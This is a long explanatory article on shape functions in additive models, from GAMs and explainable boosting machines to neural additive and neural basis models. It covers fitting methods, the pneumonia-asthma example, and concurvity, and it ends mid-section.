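# Shape functions as explanations, from generalized additive models to neural additive models and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

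## What is a shape function, and what does plotting it guarantee?

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up one curve per input feature. Each curve is called a shape function. For example, a GAM that predicts death from pneumonia using age, blood pressure and blood urea consists of a constant and three shape functions, one for each feature. Anyone who has the three plots and the constant has the entire model and can work out its predictions by hand. This makes GAMs attractive in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where people want to inspect a model before they rely on it.

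*Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) introduced this class of models. Later, explainable boosting machines used decision trees to fit the curves, and neural additive models used neural networks. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a more distant relative, also consist of one-dimensional curves but stack them in layers.

### From straight lines to curves

Linear regression predicts the expected outcome as a constant plus a multiple of each feature:

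E[y | x] = β0 + β1x1 + ... + βDxD

Each term is a straight line. The coefficient β1 is the change in the expected outcome when x1 goes up by one unit, and it is the same change at every value of x1 and for every setting of the other features. If the outcome is binary, such a sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it cannot serve as a probability. Logistic regression therefore equates the sum with the log-odds of the probability p:

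log[p / (1 − p)] = β0 + β1x1 + ... + βDxD

The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, and their logarithm, the log-odds, can take any value. The log-odds are 0 for a probability of 50%, about −1.4 for 20%, and about +1.4 for 80%.

Hastie and Tibshirani kept the sum and gave up the straight lines. In place of each βjxj they put a smooth function of xj, with no formula fixed in advance, and estimated it from the data. In the notation of most later papers the model is

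g(E[y | x]) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fD(xD)

The right-hand side is the score. The function g is the link function, which relates the expected outcome to the score, and Wood, in *GAMs*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as known, smooth and monotonic. "Known" means that the analyst picks it before fitting. Monotonicity matters because it lets a reader go backwards, from a score to one definite prediction. For a numerical outcome such as a house price, g is usually the identity, and the score simply is the prediction. For a binary outcome g is the log-odds function, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score back into a probability. (Several papers name the logistic function as the link. Strictly, the logistic function is this inverse.)

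Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, call each fj a "shape function" and open with two examples. The first uses 10,000 points generated from y = x1 + x2² + √x3 + log(x4) + exp(x5) + 2 sin(x6) plus random noise. An additive model can fit these data perfectly apart from the noise, and each of its six plots shows one term of the formula, such as the line, the parabola or the root. The second example models the compressive strength of 1,030 real concrete samples. The fitted curve for cement content is nearly straight, but the curves for water content and age bend strongly. A linear model would have to describe the effect of age with a single slope, and Lou and colleagues argue that interpreting that slope would be misleading.

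The formula still doesn't determine the curves uniquely. Adding 3 to the curve for age and subtracting 3 from the curve for blood pressure moves both plots but leaves every score unchanged. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe this as the most salient way in which a sum fails to determine its parts. The usual remedy is to centre each curve, shifting it up or down until its average over the training data is zero, and adjust the constant to compensate. Hastie and Tibshirani already imposed this condition. Wood, in *Identifiability constraints*, a manual page for the statistical package mgcv, gives it as the default and mentions the alternative of forcing a curve through zero at a point the analyst chooses.

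After centring, β0 is the average score, and a positive height on a curve means that this value of the feature adds more to the score than the feature does on average. Heights therefore depend on the training population. If risk rises with age, centring the same model on an older population would lower the whole age curve and raise β0. The difference between two points on one curve does not depend on the centring, so it is safer to interpret than the height of either point.

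### What the sum guarantees

The first guarantee is completeness, which means that the plotted curves and the constant add up exactly to the model's score. To make a prediction, a reader finds each feature's value on the horizontal axis of its plot, reads off the height, adds the heights to the constant and applies the inverse of the link function. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2021) stress that their graphs are "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on survival analysis, defines a model as "glass-box" if a collection of simple plots can describe it completely.

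A GAM's complete description is useful because each shape function is a curve over one feature, which can be plotted. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) points out that every function is a sum of this general kind if its terms may depend on any number of features together. A single term in forty variables is also a complete description, but it can't be plotted.

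The same restriction makes the model separable, meaning that changing one feature shifts the score by an amount that does not depend on the other features. If feature j changes from a to b and the others stay fixed, every other term cancels and the score changes by fj(b) − fj(a) for any person, in the data or not. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) therefore classifies GAMs as "additively separable" functions.

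The converse also holds. If a function has this property for all its features, we can start from a reference person and change one feature at a time until we reach any other person. The effect of each change on the score doesn't depend on the earlier changes, so the final score is a constant plus one function per feature. Separability is therefore equivalent to additivity, which is a strong assumption. If ten more years of age add more to the score of smokers than to that of non-smokers, no GAM over age and smoking can represent that difference.

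A model with D features has D curves to read. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and an additive model predicts for all of them using only a hundred curve heights and a constant. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes GAMs as interpretable because each function involves one feature and the whole model is easy to visualise. Agarwal and colleagues note that the whole model fits on a single page when there are few inputs.

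But the guarantee covers only the number of plots. *BAM* (2026) argues that free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own, and Lou and colleagues themselves rank additive models below linear ones for intelligibility, presumably because a slope is a single number, unlike a curve. The features must also mean something to the reader, a condition Agarwal and colleagues state in a footnote.

Because the terms are separate, a person can edit the model by redrawing one curve without changing the others. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool for this and, in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe a physician using it on a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis. The data came from 26,564 patients, and the model had 90 features, 83 of them keywords from the patients' complaints.

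The curve for body temperature had the expected U-shape in log-odds, with higher risk for both fever and hypothermia, but it also had a peak near 96°F. The physician knew of no physiological reason for a child to be in more danger at 96°F than at 95°F, so they replaced the stretch from 95°F to 96.5°F with a straight line. They also flattened a dip between 103°F and 104°F, which may have reflected delayed treatment and could have made sick children look healthier than they were. Neither edit changed the other 89 curves, and all children with the same temperature had their scores changed by the same amount.

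This independence is a property of the formula and does not make editing harmless. The other curves were fitted together with the old temperature curve, so they may no longer be the best fit alongside the new one. An edit also affects some groups more than others. Wang and colleagues give the example of a correction to the risk of elderly patients, which affects women disproportionately because women live longer.

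### Scores and probabilities

With a binary outcome, the vertical axis of each plot is in log-odds, which is probably where most misreadings of these plots begin. In an invented pneumonia model, the age curve has a height of +0.2 at 70 and +0.7 at 80. Moving age from 70 to 80 therefore adds 0.5 to any patient's log-odds, whatever their blood pressure and urea.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
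| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age 70 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Blood pressure | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Blood urea | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Score at 70 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Risk at 70 | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Score at 80 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Risk at 80 | 26.9% | 4.7% |

The same ten years add almost nine percentage points to patient A's risk and less than two to patient B's, because separability holds only for the score, not for the probability. Agarwal and colleagues write that a feature's impact on the prediction does not rely on the other features. This is exact for a regression model with the identity link, but for a classifier it is exact only in log-odds. The inverse link is S-shaped, so a small step in the score changes the probability by p(1 − p) times that step, which is largest at a probability of 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Readers of a log-odds plot therefore cannot work out how many percentage points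 of risk another year of age adds until they know the patient's other features.

Two readings of the curve apply to every patient. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Because the inverse link always increases, the model's predicted risk rises wherever the curve rises, though the amount can differ between patients.

A constant that equals the average score is not, in general, the log-odds of the average risk. For example, the two patients at 70 have a mean score of −2.5, which corresponds to a risk of 7.6%, but their mean risk is 10.6%.

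### The model and the world

The plots describe the model completely, but that is not evidence that the curve for age describes what ageing does to people.

The standard example is asthma. Researchers found that healthcare models predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Wang and colleagues repeat the likely explanation, which is that asthmatic patients received care earlier and so more of them survived. A plot that shows a negative contribution for asthma describes such a model accurately, and the pattern may even be true of the hospital records. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would turn away patients with asthma, who did well because they were treated promptly.

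The plot is useful here because it shows the problem to a physician, who needs medical knowledge to recognize it as a problem. Zhang and colleagues complain that papers often go further and present fitted curves as facts about the real world. They urge restraint, partly because quite different sets of curves can predict about equally well.

### Partial dependence plots and SHAP values

Models that are not additive can also be plotted with one curve per feature, and these plots can look just like shape functions. They are post hoc summaries, computed after a model of any kind has been trained. A partial dependence plot shows, for each value of a feature, the model's output averaged over the other features. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) assigns each feature a number for a single prediction.

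Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, explain partial dependence plots and SHAP values by splitting a model into a constant, main effects, which depend on one feature alone, and interactions, which depend on several features jointly. A feature's partial dependence plot shows the constant plus the feature's main effect and omits its interactions. Its SHAP value is the main effect plus half of each two-feature interaction that includes it, a third of each three-feature interaction, and so on.

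The score of a GAM has no interactions, so both methods recover the centred shape function when applied to it, though partial dependence also adds the constant. For other models they can be badly wrong. For example, let x1 and x2 each be −1 or +1, independently and with equal chance, and let the model's output be x1 + 2x1x2. Raising x1 from −1 to +1 increases the output by 6 if x2 is +1 and decreases it by 2 if x2 is −1. The partial dependence plot for x1 shows the average of these changes, an increase of 2, which is wrong for both values of x2. The plot for x2 is flat, although x2 determines whether raising x1 increases or decreases the output.

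SHAP does somewhat better on the same model. At any single point, the SHAP values and the constant add up to the output, so completeness holds there. Separability does not hold. With x1 at +1, its SHAP value is 2 when x2 is +1 and 0 when x2 is −1, so no single curve over x1 can represent the values. The zero is also misleading, because it comes from a main effect of +1 and an interaction share of −1 cancelling, and flipping x1 at that point would still change the output by 2. Liu and Hiabu warn that a SHAP value of zero does not show that the feature is irrelevant.

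The same happens with real data. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) examines bicycle rentals by hour of the day, which peak at the two commutes on working days and form one broad hump around midday on days off. A curve averaged over both kinds of day describes neither. If that curve is a partial dependence plot, the underlying model may still predict both kinds correctly, in which case the plot misrepresents the model. A GAM without an interaction term for hour and type of day also learns an averaged curve, but it uses that curve to predict, so its predictions are less accurate. The plot still shows accurately what the model does, and testing on new data can reveal the model's error.

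These guarantees all follow from the model being a sum, so they hold however the curves are fitted. Splines are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, usually fitted with a penalty on wiggliness. Boosted trees form a step function from many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small neural network and trains the networks together.

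## How do splines, boosted trees and neural networks fit shape functions?

The training data for an additive model contain each person's features and outcome, but not how much age or blood pressure contributed to that outcome. The fitting algorithm has to divide the outcome among the curves, one for each feature. It also has to set how closely each curve follows the data, because a curve that passes through every point mostly reproduces noise. Splines, boosted trees and neural networks handle both problems differently, so their plotted curves look different.

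### Backfitting

Hastie and Tibshirani fitted their models by backfitting, which estimates one curve at a time and holds the others fixed. To update the curve for age, the algorithm subtracts the constant and the current heights of all the other curves from each person's outcome. The remainder, called the partial residual, is the part left for age to explain. The algorithm then fits a new age curve to the partial residuals with a smoother, which is any method of drawing a curve through a cloud of points, such as a running average. It centres this curve, moves to the next feature and keeps cycling until the curves stop changing.

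Suppose the price of a house, in thousands, is exactly 200, plus 60 if it is large or minus 60 if it is small, plus 40 if it is central or minus 40 if it is suburban. The data are three small suburban houses at 100 each, one small central house at 180, one large suburban house at 220 and three large central houses at 300 each. Each feature has only two values, so the smoother just takes averages.

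The constant is the mean price, 200, and both curves start flat. On average, the small houses cost 80 less than the mean and the large ones 80 more, so the size curve gets the heights −80 and +80. These heights are too far apart because most of the small houses are suburban, so the size curve includes part of the location effect. Subtracting the constant and the size curve leaves partial residuals of −20 for the small suburban houses, +60 for the small central one, −60 for the large suburban one and +20 for the large central ones. Averaging them by location gives −30 for the suburbs and +30 for the centre, which completes one pass. The next pass refits the size curve after subtracting the location curve.

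| Pass | Size curve | Location curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±80 | ±30 |
| 2 | ±65 | ±37.5 |
| 3 | ±61.3 | ±39.4 |
| True values | ±60 | ±40 |

The more strongly the features are correlated, the more passes this takes. A chart of average price by size would show the same ±80 as the first step, and the later passes make the shape function differ from that chart. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested a model that keeps the simple averages and only rescales each feature's set. It had the lowest average accuracy of the nine additive methods they compared.

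Binary outcomes need one more step, because subtracting log-odds from a 0 or a 1 doesn't give a meaningful residual. Hastie and Tibshirani's procedure, local scoring, replaces each outcome y with an adjusted value, the current predicted log-odds plus (y − p)/[p(1 − p)], where p is the current predicted probability. It runs a weighted version of backfitting on these values, recomputes them from the new fit and repeats.

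### Penalised splines

Backfitting works with any smoother and doesn't determine how much to smooth. Penalised splines turn that choice into a number. The analyst builds each curve as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, typically small humps that each cover a short stretch of the feature's range. The polynomial pieces join at points called knots. For a numerical outcome, the algorithm picks the weights that minimise

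Σ (y − score)² + λ1 ∫ f1''(x)² dx + ... + λD ∫ fD''(x)² dx

The first sum measures the error on the data. The other terms are roughness penalties, one per curve. The second derivative f'' measures how quickly the slope changes, so a straight line has no penalty and a wiggly curve has a large one. If λ1 is very large, f1 becomes a straight line, as in linear regression, and if it is zero, f1 can follow the noise as far as its knots allow. Software usually sets each λ by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, or by a formula that approximates cross-validation. Once the λs are fixed, the expression is quadratic in the weights, so a computer can solve for all the curves at once without cycling through them.

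The penalty is much larger for abrupt changes than for gradual ones. Halving the width of a bump in a curve without changing its height makes the second derivative four times as large and its square sixteen times as large, over half the distance, so the penalty grows eightfold. A vertical jump would have an infinite penalty. A standard penalised spline has a single λ for the whole range of a feature, so the curve cannot be stiff where risk changes slowly and flexible at the one point where it drops. This suits quantities that change gradually, but it fits poorly when a hospital treats everyone above a threshold or a data clerk fills in missing values with one number, because both can make risk change abruptly.

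The fused lasso additive model (FLAM) gives every observed value of a feature its own height and penalises the absolute differences between neighbouring heights. A rise of 1 adds the same penalty whether it happens in one jump or over fifty small steps, so the model can fit sharp jumps. But it tends to flatten small differences that do little to reduce the error, so its curves consist of long level stretches with a few steps.

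### Boosted trees

Lou and colleagues proposed building the curves from small decision trees. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) grew out of this work, and Nori and colleagues released it in 2019 in the software package InterpretML. Its main loop resembles backfitting with very small steps:

1. Set every curve to zero and the constant to the average score.
2. Compute the residuals. For a binary outcome these are y − p, the gap between what happened and the predicted probability.
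3. Fit a small tree to the residuals using the first feature only. The tree might divide patients at age 67 and assign one value to each side.
4. Multiply the tree's values by the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01, and add them to the curve for that feature.
5. Recompute the residuals, move to the next feature, and continue cycling until predictions on held-out validation data stop improving.

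Zhang and colleagues point out that backfitting draws a new curve at each visit, whereas boosting only adds to the existing one. Boosting's small steps change how the effect is divided between correlated features. With the eight houses and a learning rate of 0.01, the first tree moves the size curve by 0.8 instead of 80, and the location curve then moves by about 0.7. Neither feature gets the shared part of the effect just because the algorithm visited it first, and with enough cycles the curves still approach ±60 and ±40.

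Ordinary gradient boosting is greedy, meaning that each step uses whichever feature reduces the error most. In the house example, a greedy version would use its first 29 trees to fit size before using location. With dozens of features and early stopping, a weak feature that is correlated with a strong one may get hardly any trees, and its plot will be almost flat. Chang and colleagues say that EBMs cycle through the features in a fixed order to avoid this.

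The trees for one feature add up to a step function, so the software can merge thousands of them into a single table of step heights after training. Readers can then interpret the table without looking at the trees.

EBMs also use bagging, fitting the model many times on different random samples of the training data and averaging the results. Chang and colleagues used 100 such samples, with another 100 inside the boosting steps. The steps in the curve fall in slightly different places in each fit, so the average is less blocky than any single fit. The spread of the fits gives the error bars on an EBM plot, which show how much a curve depends on which patients were in the sample. If trees tend to put a false step at the same place in every sample, the error bars there will be narrow even though the step is false.

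### Neural additive models

Agarwal and colleagues train the feature networks of a neural additive model (NAM) together by gradient descent. For a binary outcome with the usual loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − y. Because the score is a sum, this derivative is the same for every network's output for a given patient, and each network's curve is adjusted at that patient's value of its own feature. The derivative is the boosting residual with its sign reversed, but gradient descent updates all the curves at once instead of cycling through the features.

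The difficulty was getting networks to draw jumps. A standard hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight, adds a bias and applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A steep rise needs a very large weight, and gradient descent rarely gets there. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, each with its own random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and 100 labels drawn from it. The right curve for these data is pure jaggedness. A ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units still drew a fairly smooth line after 10,000 passes through the data, as did a network with three hidden layers. (The problem disappeared when each training step used the full dataset instead of small batches, so it comes from the training and not from a limit on what ReLU networks can represent.)

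Their remedy was the exp-centred unit, or ExU, which computes

h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

where w and b are the learned weight and bias and f is the activation function. The slope is e^w, so modest weights produce steep slopes: about 20 for w = 3 and about 55 for w = 4. Agarwal and colleagues start the weights in roughly this range and cap the ReLU, in their experiments at 1. With w = 4, such a unit rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of 0.018 and is flat everywhere else, which is close to a single step. A network of these units fitted the jagged test data far better.

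A model that can fit random labels will also fit noise in real data, so NAMs with ExU units need strong regularisation, meaning measures that hold a model back from overfitting. Agarwal and colleagues use four:

- Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. For age in an intensive care dataset, the curves with some units switched off were jagged, while the full network's curve was much smoother.
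- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- An output penalty on the squared height of each curve keeps it near zero unless the data support an effect.
- Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks at random, so that correlated features share an effect instead of one feature taking all of it.

*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, 2026) still lists the same four regularization methods for NAMs. But feature dropout may matter less in practice than its description suggests, since its rate in Agarwal and colleagues' tuned settings is zero for four of five datasets and 0.05 for the fifth.

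The final model is an ensemble, usually of 2 to 100 NAMs trained from different random starts or data splits. Predictions use the average of their curves, and the plots show the individual curves as thin lines behind the average. Where the lines spread apart, usually in regions with few data points, the curve is uncertain.

It is doubtful whether ExU units are worth using. In the original paper, Agarwal and colleagues chose ordinary ReLU networks for three of the five datasets after tuning. On the intensive care data, the two kinds of unit were about equally accurate, but the ExU curves were jumpier. They reported a clear advantage for ExU only on credit card fraud. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing later work, conclude that standard ReLU units appear to do better in practice.

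The work they cite is *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* by Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), who used ExU units for their NAM comparisons. They generated noisy data from known curves, including a parabola and a flat line. The NAM's parabola was jumpy and fitted poorly, and the model also showed an effect for the feature that had none. Their Bayesian version, which learns from the data how strongly to penalise each network, recovered both curves.

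However, Bouchiat and colleagues found that the members of a ReLU ensemble tend to converge on nearly the same curve, so the thin lines lie close together even where the data provide little evidence. A reader who treats their spread as an error bar will therefore probably be overconfident. ExU units partly restored the spread, which is why the comparison used them.

*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) raises a different objection to ExU units, arguing that because e^w is always positive, an ExU unit with a ReLU activation outputs zero for every negative input and cannot learn from those inputs. The proof omits the bias b, which changes where each unit outputs zero, so it doesn't show that a whole network cannot respond to negative inputs. But a capped unit does learn only from the few data points in the narrow interval where its output rises. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*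 (2026) keeps the exponential slope but replaces the capped ReLU with smooth activation functions, so which unit to use is still an open question.

### Neural basis models

With three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, each feature's network in a NAM has 6,401 parameters, even if its curve turns out to be a straight line. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, train one network for all features instead. It takes a single number as input and has B outputs, h1 to hB, which serve as shared basis functions. The curve for feature i is a weighted sum of them:

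fi(xi) = ai1 h1(xi) + ai2 h2(xi) + ... + aiB hB(xi)

Only the weights a are specific to each feature. The construction is the same as a spline's, except that the model learns the basis functions from the data and shares them across features. The features therefore need comparable scales, so Radenovic and colleagues rescale them before training, in some datasets to the range 0 to 1. The model is still a GAM, so completeness and separability hold.

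With B = 100, the neural basis model's shared network has 62,820 parameters and each feature adds about 100 more, whereas each feature in a NAM adds about 6,400. The two models are about the same size at ten features, but the NAM is almost nine times as large at 100 features and about 39 times as large at 1,000. For a collection of news articles with 146,016 word features, Radenovic and colleagues count 984 million parameters for a NAM and 18 million for the neural basis model.

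Sharing also makes the curves more repeatable. Radenovic and colleagues trained each kind of model 100 times on Californian house prices, changing only the random starting values. The standard deviation of the curves, averaged over the features, was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for neural basis models. The NAM curves diverged most where there were few houses. The neural basis model's curves agree there, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right, because their shape comes largely from basis functions learned partly from other features and other houses.

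### How the fitting method changes the plots

Chang and colleagues tested how much these differences matter to someone reading the plots. They trained nine kinds of GAM on ten classification datasets from medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail, with 457 to 284,807 records and 6 to 57 features, and tuned each method separately. The nine included splines, FLAM, EBMs, a greedy variant of the EBM, and a GAM built with the boosting package XGBoost, limited to trees with a single split. They did not test NAMs. EBMs, XGBoost, FLAM and splines were almost equally accurate, with average scores within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

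The models' curves differed much more than their accuracy. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, race had almost no effect on the greedy EBM's predicted risk of reoffending but a strong effect on the spline model's. For length of stay, FLAM's curve was flat, while the spline's rose steeply. Part of that rise is in a range with few defendants, and Chang and colleagues warn that splines extrapolate too confidently in such regions.

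The clearest test of smoothing comes from records of intensive care patients, where the cause of one jump is known. Doctors often don't measure the PF ratio, which shows how well the lungs transfer oxygen to the blood, in healthier patients. Whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332, so a large group of low-risk patients has exactly that value, and an accurate curve must drop sharply there. The EBM and FLAM curves both did. The spline could not represent the drop and instead curved down across the whole range from 300 to 600, so it underestimated the risk of patients who really had values in that range.

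For systolic blood pressure, the EBM and XGBoost curves dipped near 175, 200 and 225, while the spline and FLAM curves did not. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors intervening more aggressively once blood pressure reaches certain levels. Risk rises with blood pressure up to each level, but patients just above it do better than those just below because of the treatment.

This explanation is plausible, but another of their experiments weakens it. They kept the real patients' features and replaced the outcomes with ones generated from a known GAM, to compare each fitted curve with the true one. When the true blood pressure curve was a smooth spline, the tree methods still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. So two of the three dips in the real data are at pressures where tree methods produce steps even when the true curve has none. Agarwal and colleagues' NAM supports the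 treatment explanation, because it contains no trees and has jumps at the same three pressures, although it does contain ExU units, which its designers chose because they can fit jumps.

Chang and colleagues repeated the exercise with five different generators, including splines, trees and straight lines, on six datasets. Each method tended to do best on data it had generated. They therefore scored each method by its worst result, on a scale where 0 is the least faithful method in a comparison and 100 is the most faithful.

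| Method | Drop at PF ratio 332 | Dips in blood pressure | Worst-case fidelity | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | yes | yes | 38.1 | 20.4 |
| XGBoost | yes | yes | 52.2 | 18.8 |
| FLAM | yes | no | 53.8 | 17.2 |
| Spline | no | no | 35.1 | 19.3 |

The fidelity scores are averages over the six datasets. No method scores close to 100, so each fits some kinds of true curve poorly. Splines had the largest gap between their accuracy and fidelity rankings, particularly when the true curves were jumpy. An analyst who chose a model for its predictive accuracy would therefore be most likely to get the wrong curves with splines.

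Feature density, in the last column, measures how widely a model spreads its predictions over the features. Chang and colleagues reduce a trained model to its constant, then restore one curve at a time, always choosing the most useful one left, and record the error. The density is close to 0 if a few curves recover nearly all the accuracy and close to 50 if the model needs all of them about equally. The greedy EBM had the lowest average, 16.2, and FLAM the next lowest. Splines were inconsistent, with the lowest density of all methods on one dataset and the highest on another.

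A model that uses few features is easier to read, but its flat curves are easy to misinterpret. The greedy EBM's flat curve for race doesn't show that the data are free of racial differences, since correlated features can carry the same information. Similarly, Bouchiat and colleagues' Bayesian model did not use patients' bicarbonate levels, although low bicarbonate is a known warning sign, because another blood measurement already contained the information.

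Sparse models can also predict worse for small groups. On census data used to predict income, the greedy EBM's prediction loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". For Black people, a much larger group, the increase was about the same as for white people. On the COMPAS data, the loss rose by 6% for Asian defendants and fell by 2% for Native Americans, but these groups had only 31 and 11 people, so the results are too noisy to add much.

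Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs. They rank five methods on six properties and add up the ranks, which puts EBMs narrowly ahead of XGBoost, followed by FLAM, splines and logistic regression. This ranking counts high feature density in a method's favor. Without that property, XGBoost leads clearly, and EBMs and FLAM nearly tie. Splines stay well behind either way, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the small datasets common in the spline literature, where assuming smoothness can make up for a lack of data. Rich Caruana, one of the coauthors, also helped develop the boosted-tree method.

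They note that most published studies using GAMs to find patterns, in fields from ecology to air pollution, tried only one fitting method, typically splines. Fitting a second method with the opposite tendency is an easy check. If a spline and an EBM both show risk rising after 80, the rise probably doesn't come from the fitting method. If only the EBM shows a dip at 175, the analyst has to look at the patients around that value before deciding whether the spline smoothed away a real effect or the trees produced a false one.

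## What can be concluded from a fitted curve?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned this too and worried about what else they might have learned, so they chose logistic regression for real patients.

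In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their data cover 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 1,542 of the patients died. The model is a GA2M, a GAM with extra terms for pairs of features, and it has 46 curves and ten pair terms. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On held-out patients the GA2M scored 0.858, a plain GAM 0.854, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843.

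Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its shape function has only two points, and the point for patients with asthma was lower. This was because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care and were treated promptly. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

The curve is accurate, but it compares patients with and without asthma under the treatment each group received. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to patients with asthma if it sent them home, and the records contain little information about that because hospitals rarely did so.

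Testing the model on new patients doesn't reveal the problem. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that predicting a lower risk for asthma makes the model more accurate on the test set. He considers it a good model for a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to forecast outcomes under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

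Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma curve. An analyst can set both of its points to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. An expert has to choose the height of the redrawn curve, since the data don't contain it. Both repairs probably lower the model's accuracy on the test set, which is a reason not to judge them by test accuracy.

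Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature changes the curves of correlated features. If asthma were deleted from the data and the model retrained, wheezing and chronic lung disease could take over part of the asthma effect, and the analyst would then have to find it in their curves. Even with asthma in the model, the curves for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive treatment explains these patterns too, and note that the original project had not recognized either one.

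Other curves in the model are harder to explain. Predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's insurance and how soon they see a doctor. It jumps again at 86, where the error bars are wider. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the fit. The heart rate curve is nearly flat from 40 to 120, but this is no evidence that those rates carry similar risk, because no patient in the data has a recorded value in that range. For 91% of patients, heart rate is recorded as zero, apparently because whoever recorded the data entered normal or missing values that way.

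### Concurvity

Patients with asthma did die less often, so any accurate model of these records would probably contain the pattern. But when features are related to each other, the data may not even determine whether a curve rises or falls.

Centring rules out only shifts of a constant from one curve to another, so different centred curves can still fit the same data equally well. The eight houses used earlier to illustrate backfitting had prices of exactly 200, plus or minus 60 for size and plus or minus 40 for location. If we remove the small central house and the large suburban house, the three remaining small houses are all suburban and cost 100, and the three remaining large ones are all central and cost 300. Centred curves of ±60 for size and ±40 for location fit these prices perfectly, but so do ±100 and 0, or ±20 and ±80. The three models' predictions differ only for kinds of house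 that are not in the data. For a small central house, they are 180, 100 and 260 respectively.

With the two missing houses back in the data, a fitting algorithm can recover the true curves, but the split between size and location depends entirely on those two houses. If each had sold for 200, the best-fitting curves would have been ±50 for both features. Real prices contain noise, so a few unusual records can determine which of two correlated features appears to matter more.

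The general name for this problem is concurvity, a term that Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1989. It occurs when a sum of curves of other features closely imitates a curve of feature i:

hi(xi) ≈ Σj≠i hj(xj)

An analyst can then add any multiple Δ of hi to the curve of feature i and subtract the same multiple of each hj from the others:

Σd fd(xd) ≈ [fi(xi) + Δhi(xi)] + Σj≠i [fj(xj) − Δhj(xj)]

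If the imitation is exact, everyone in the data keeps the same score for every Δ. Centring the curves does not rule out these changes, because the functions h can be centred too, and the altered curves then all average zero. A large enough Δ can turn a rising curve into a falling one.

Checking for correlations between features can miss concurvity. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) let x1 follow a normal distribution centred on zero and set x2 to the absolute value of x1. Their correlation is zero, since x2 is large at both ends of x1's range. But a V-shaped curve over x1 has exactly the same values as a straight line over x2, so a model can use either one, or any mixture of them. Linear regression doesn't have this problem because it cannot fit a V-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues point out that very flexible curves, such as those of neural additive models,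 make concurvity worse.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with an example from a 2022 paper by Kovács. Three features, X1, X2 and X3, are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Four more depend on them, and the outcome Y depends directly on only three of the seven:

X4 = X2³ + X3² + noise

X5 = X3² + noise

X6 = X2² + X4² + noise

X7 = X1X2 + noise

Y = 2X1² + X5³ + 2 sin(X6) + noise

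The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the features and 0.5 in the outcome. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models five times on each of several subsets of the features. The average test error was 0.528 with X1, X5 and X6, the features in the formula for Y. It was 0.539 with X3 in place of X5, and 0.521 with all seven features. The gap of 0.011 between the two three-feature models is about as large as the variation between training runs.

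This near-tie follows from the formulas. X5 is almost X3², so X5³ is almost X3⁶, and a curve over X3 can represent the same effect. Because the noise in Y alone produces an error of 0.500, this substitution raises the lowest achievable error only to about 0.503. Someone who sees the plots for X1, X3 and X6 would conclude that X3 matters but would not learn about X5. This is harmless for predicting Y as long as X5 continues to follow X3². But if someone changed X5 directly, the model's predictions would not reflect the resulting change in Y.

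### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues propose to discourage concurvity during training. Their method adds a penalty to the usual error, so the algorithm minimises

error + λR

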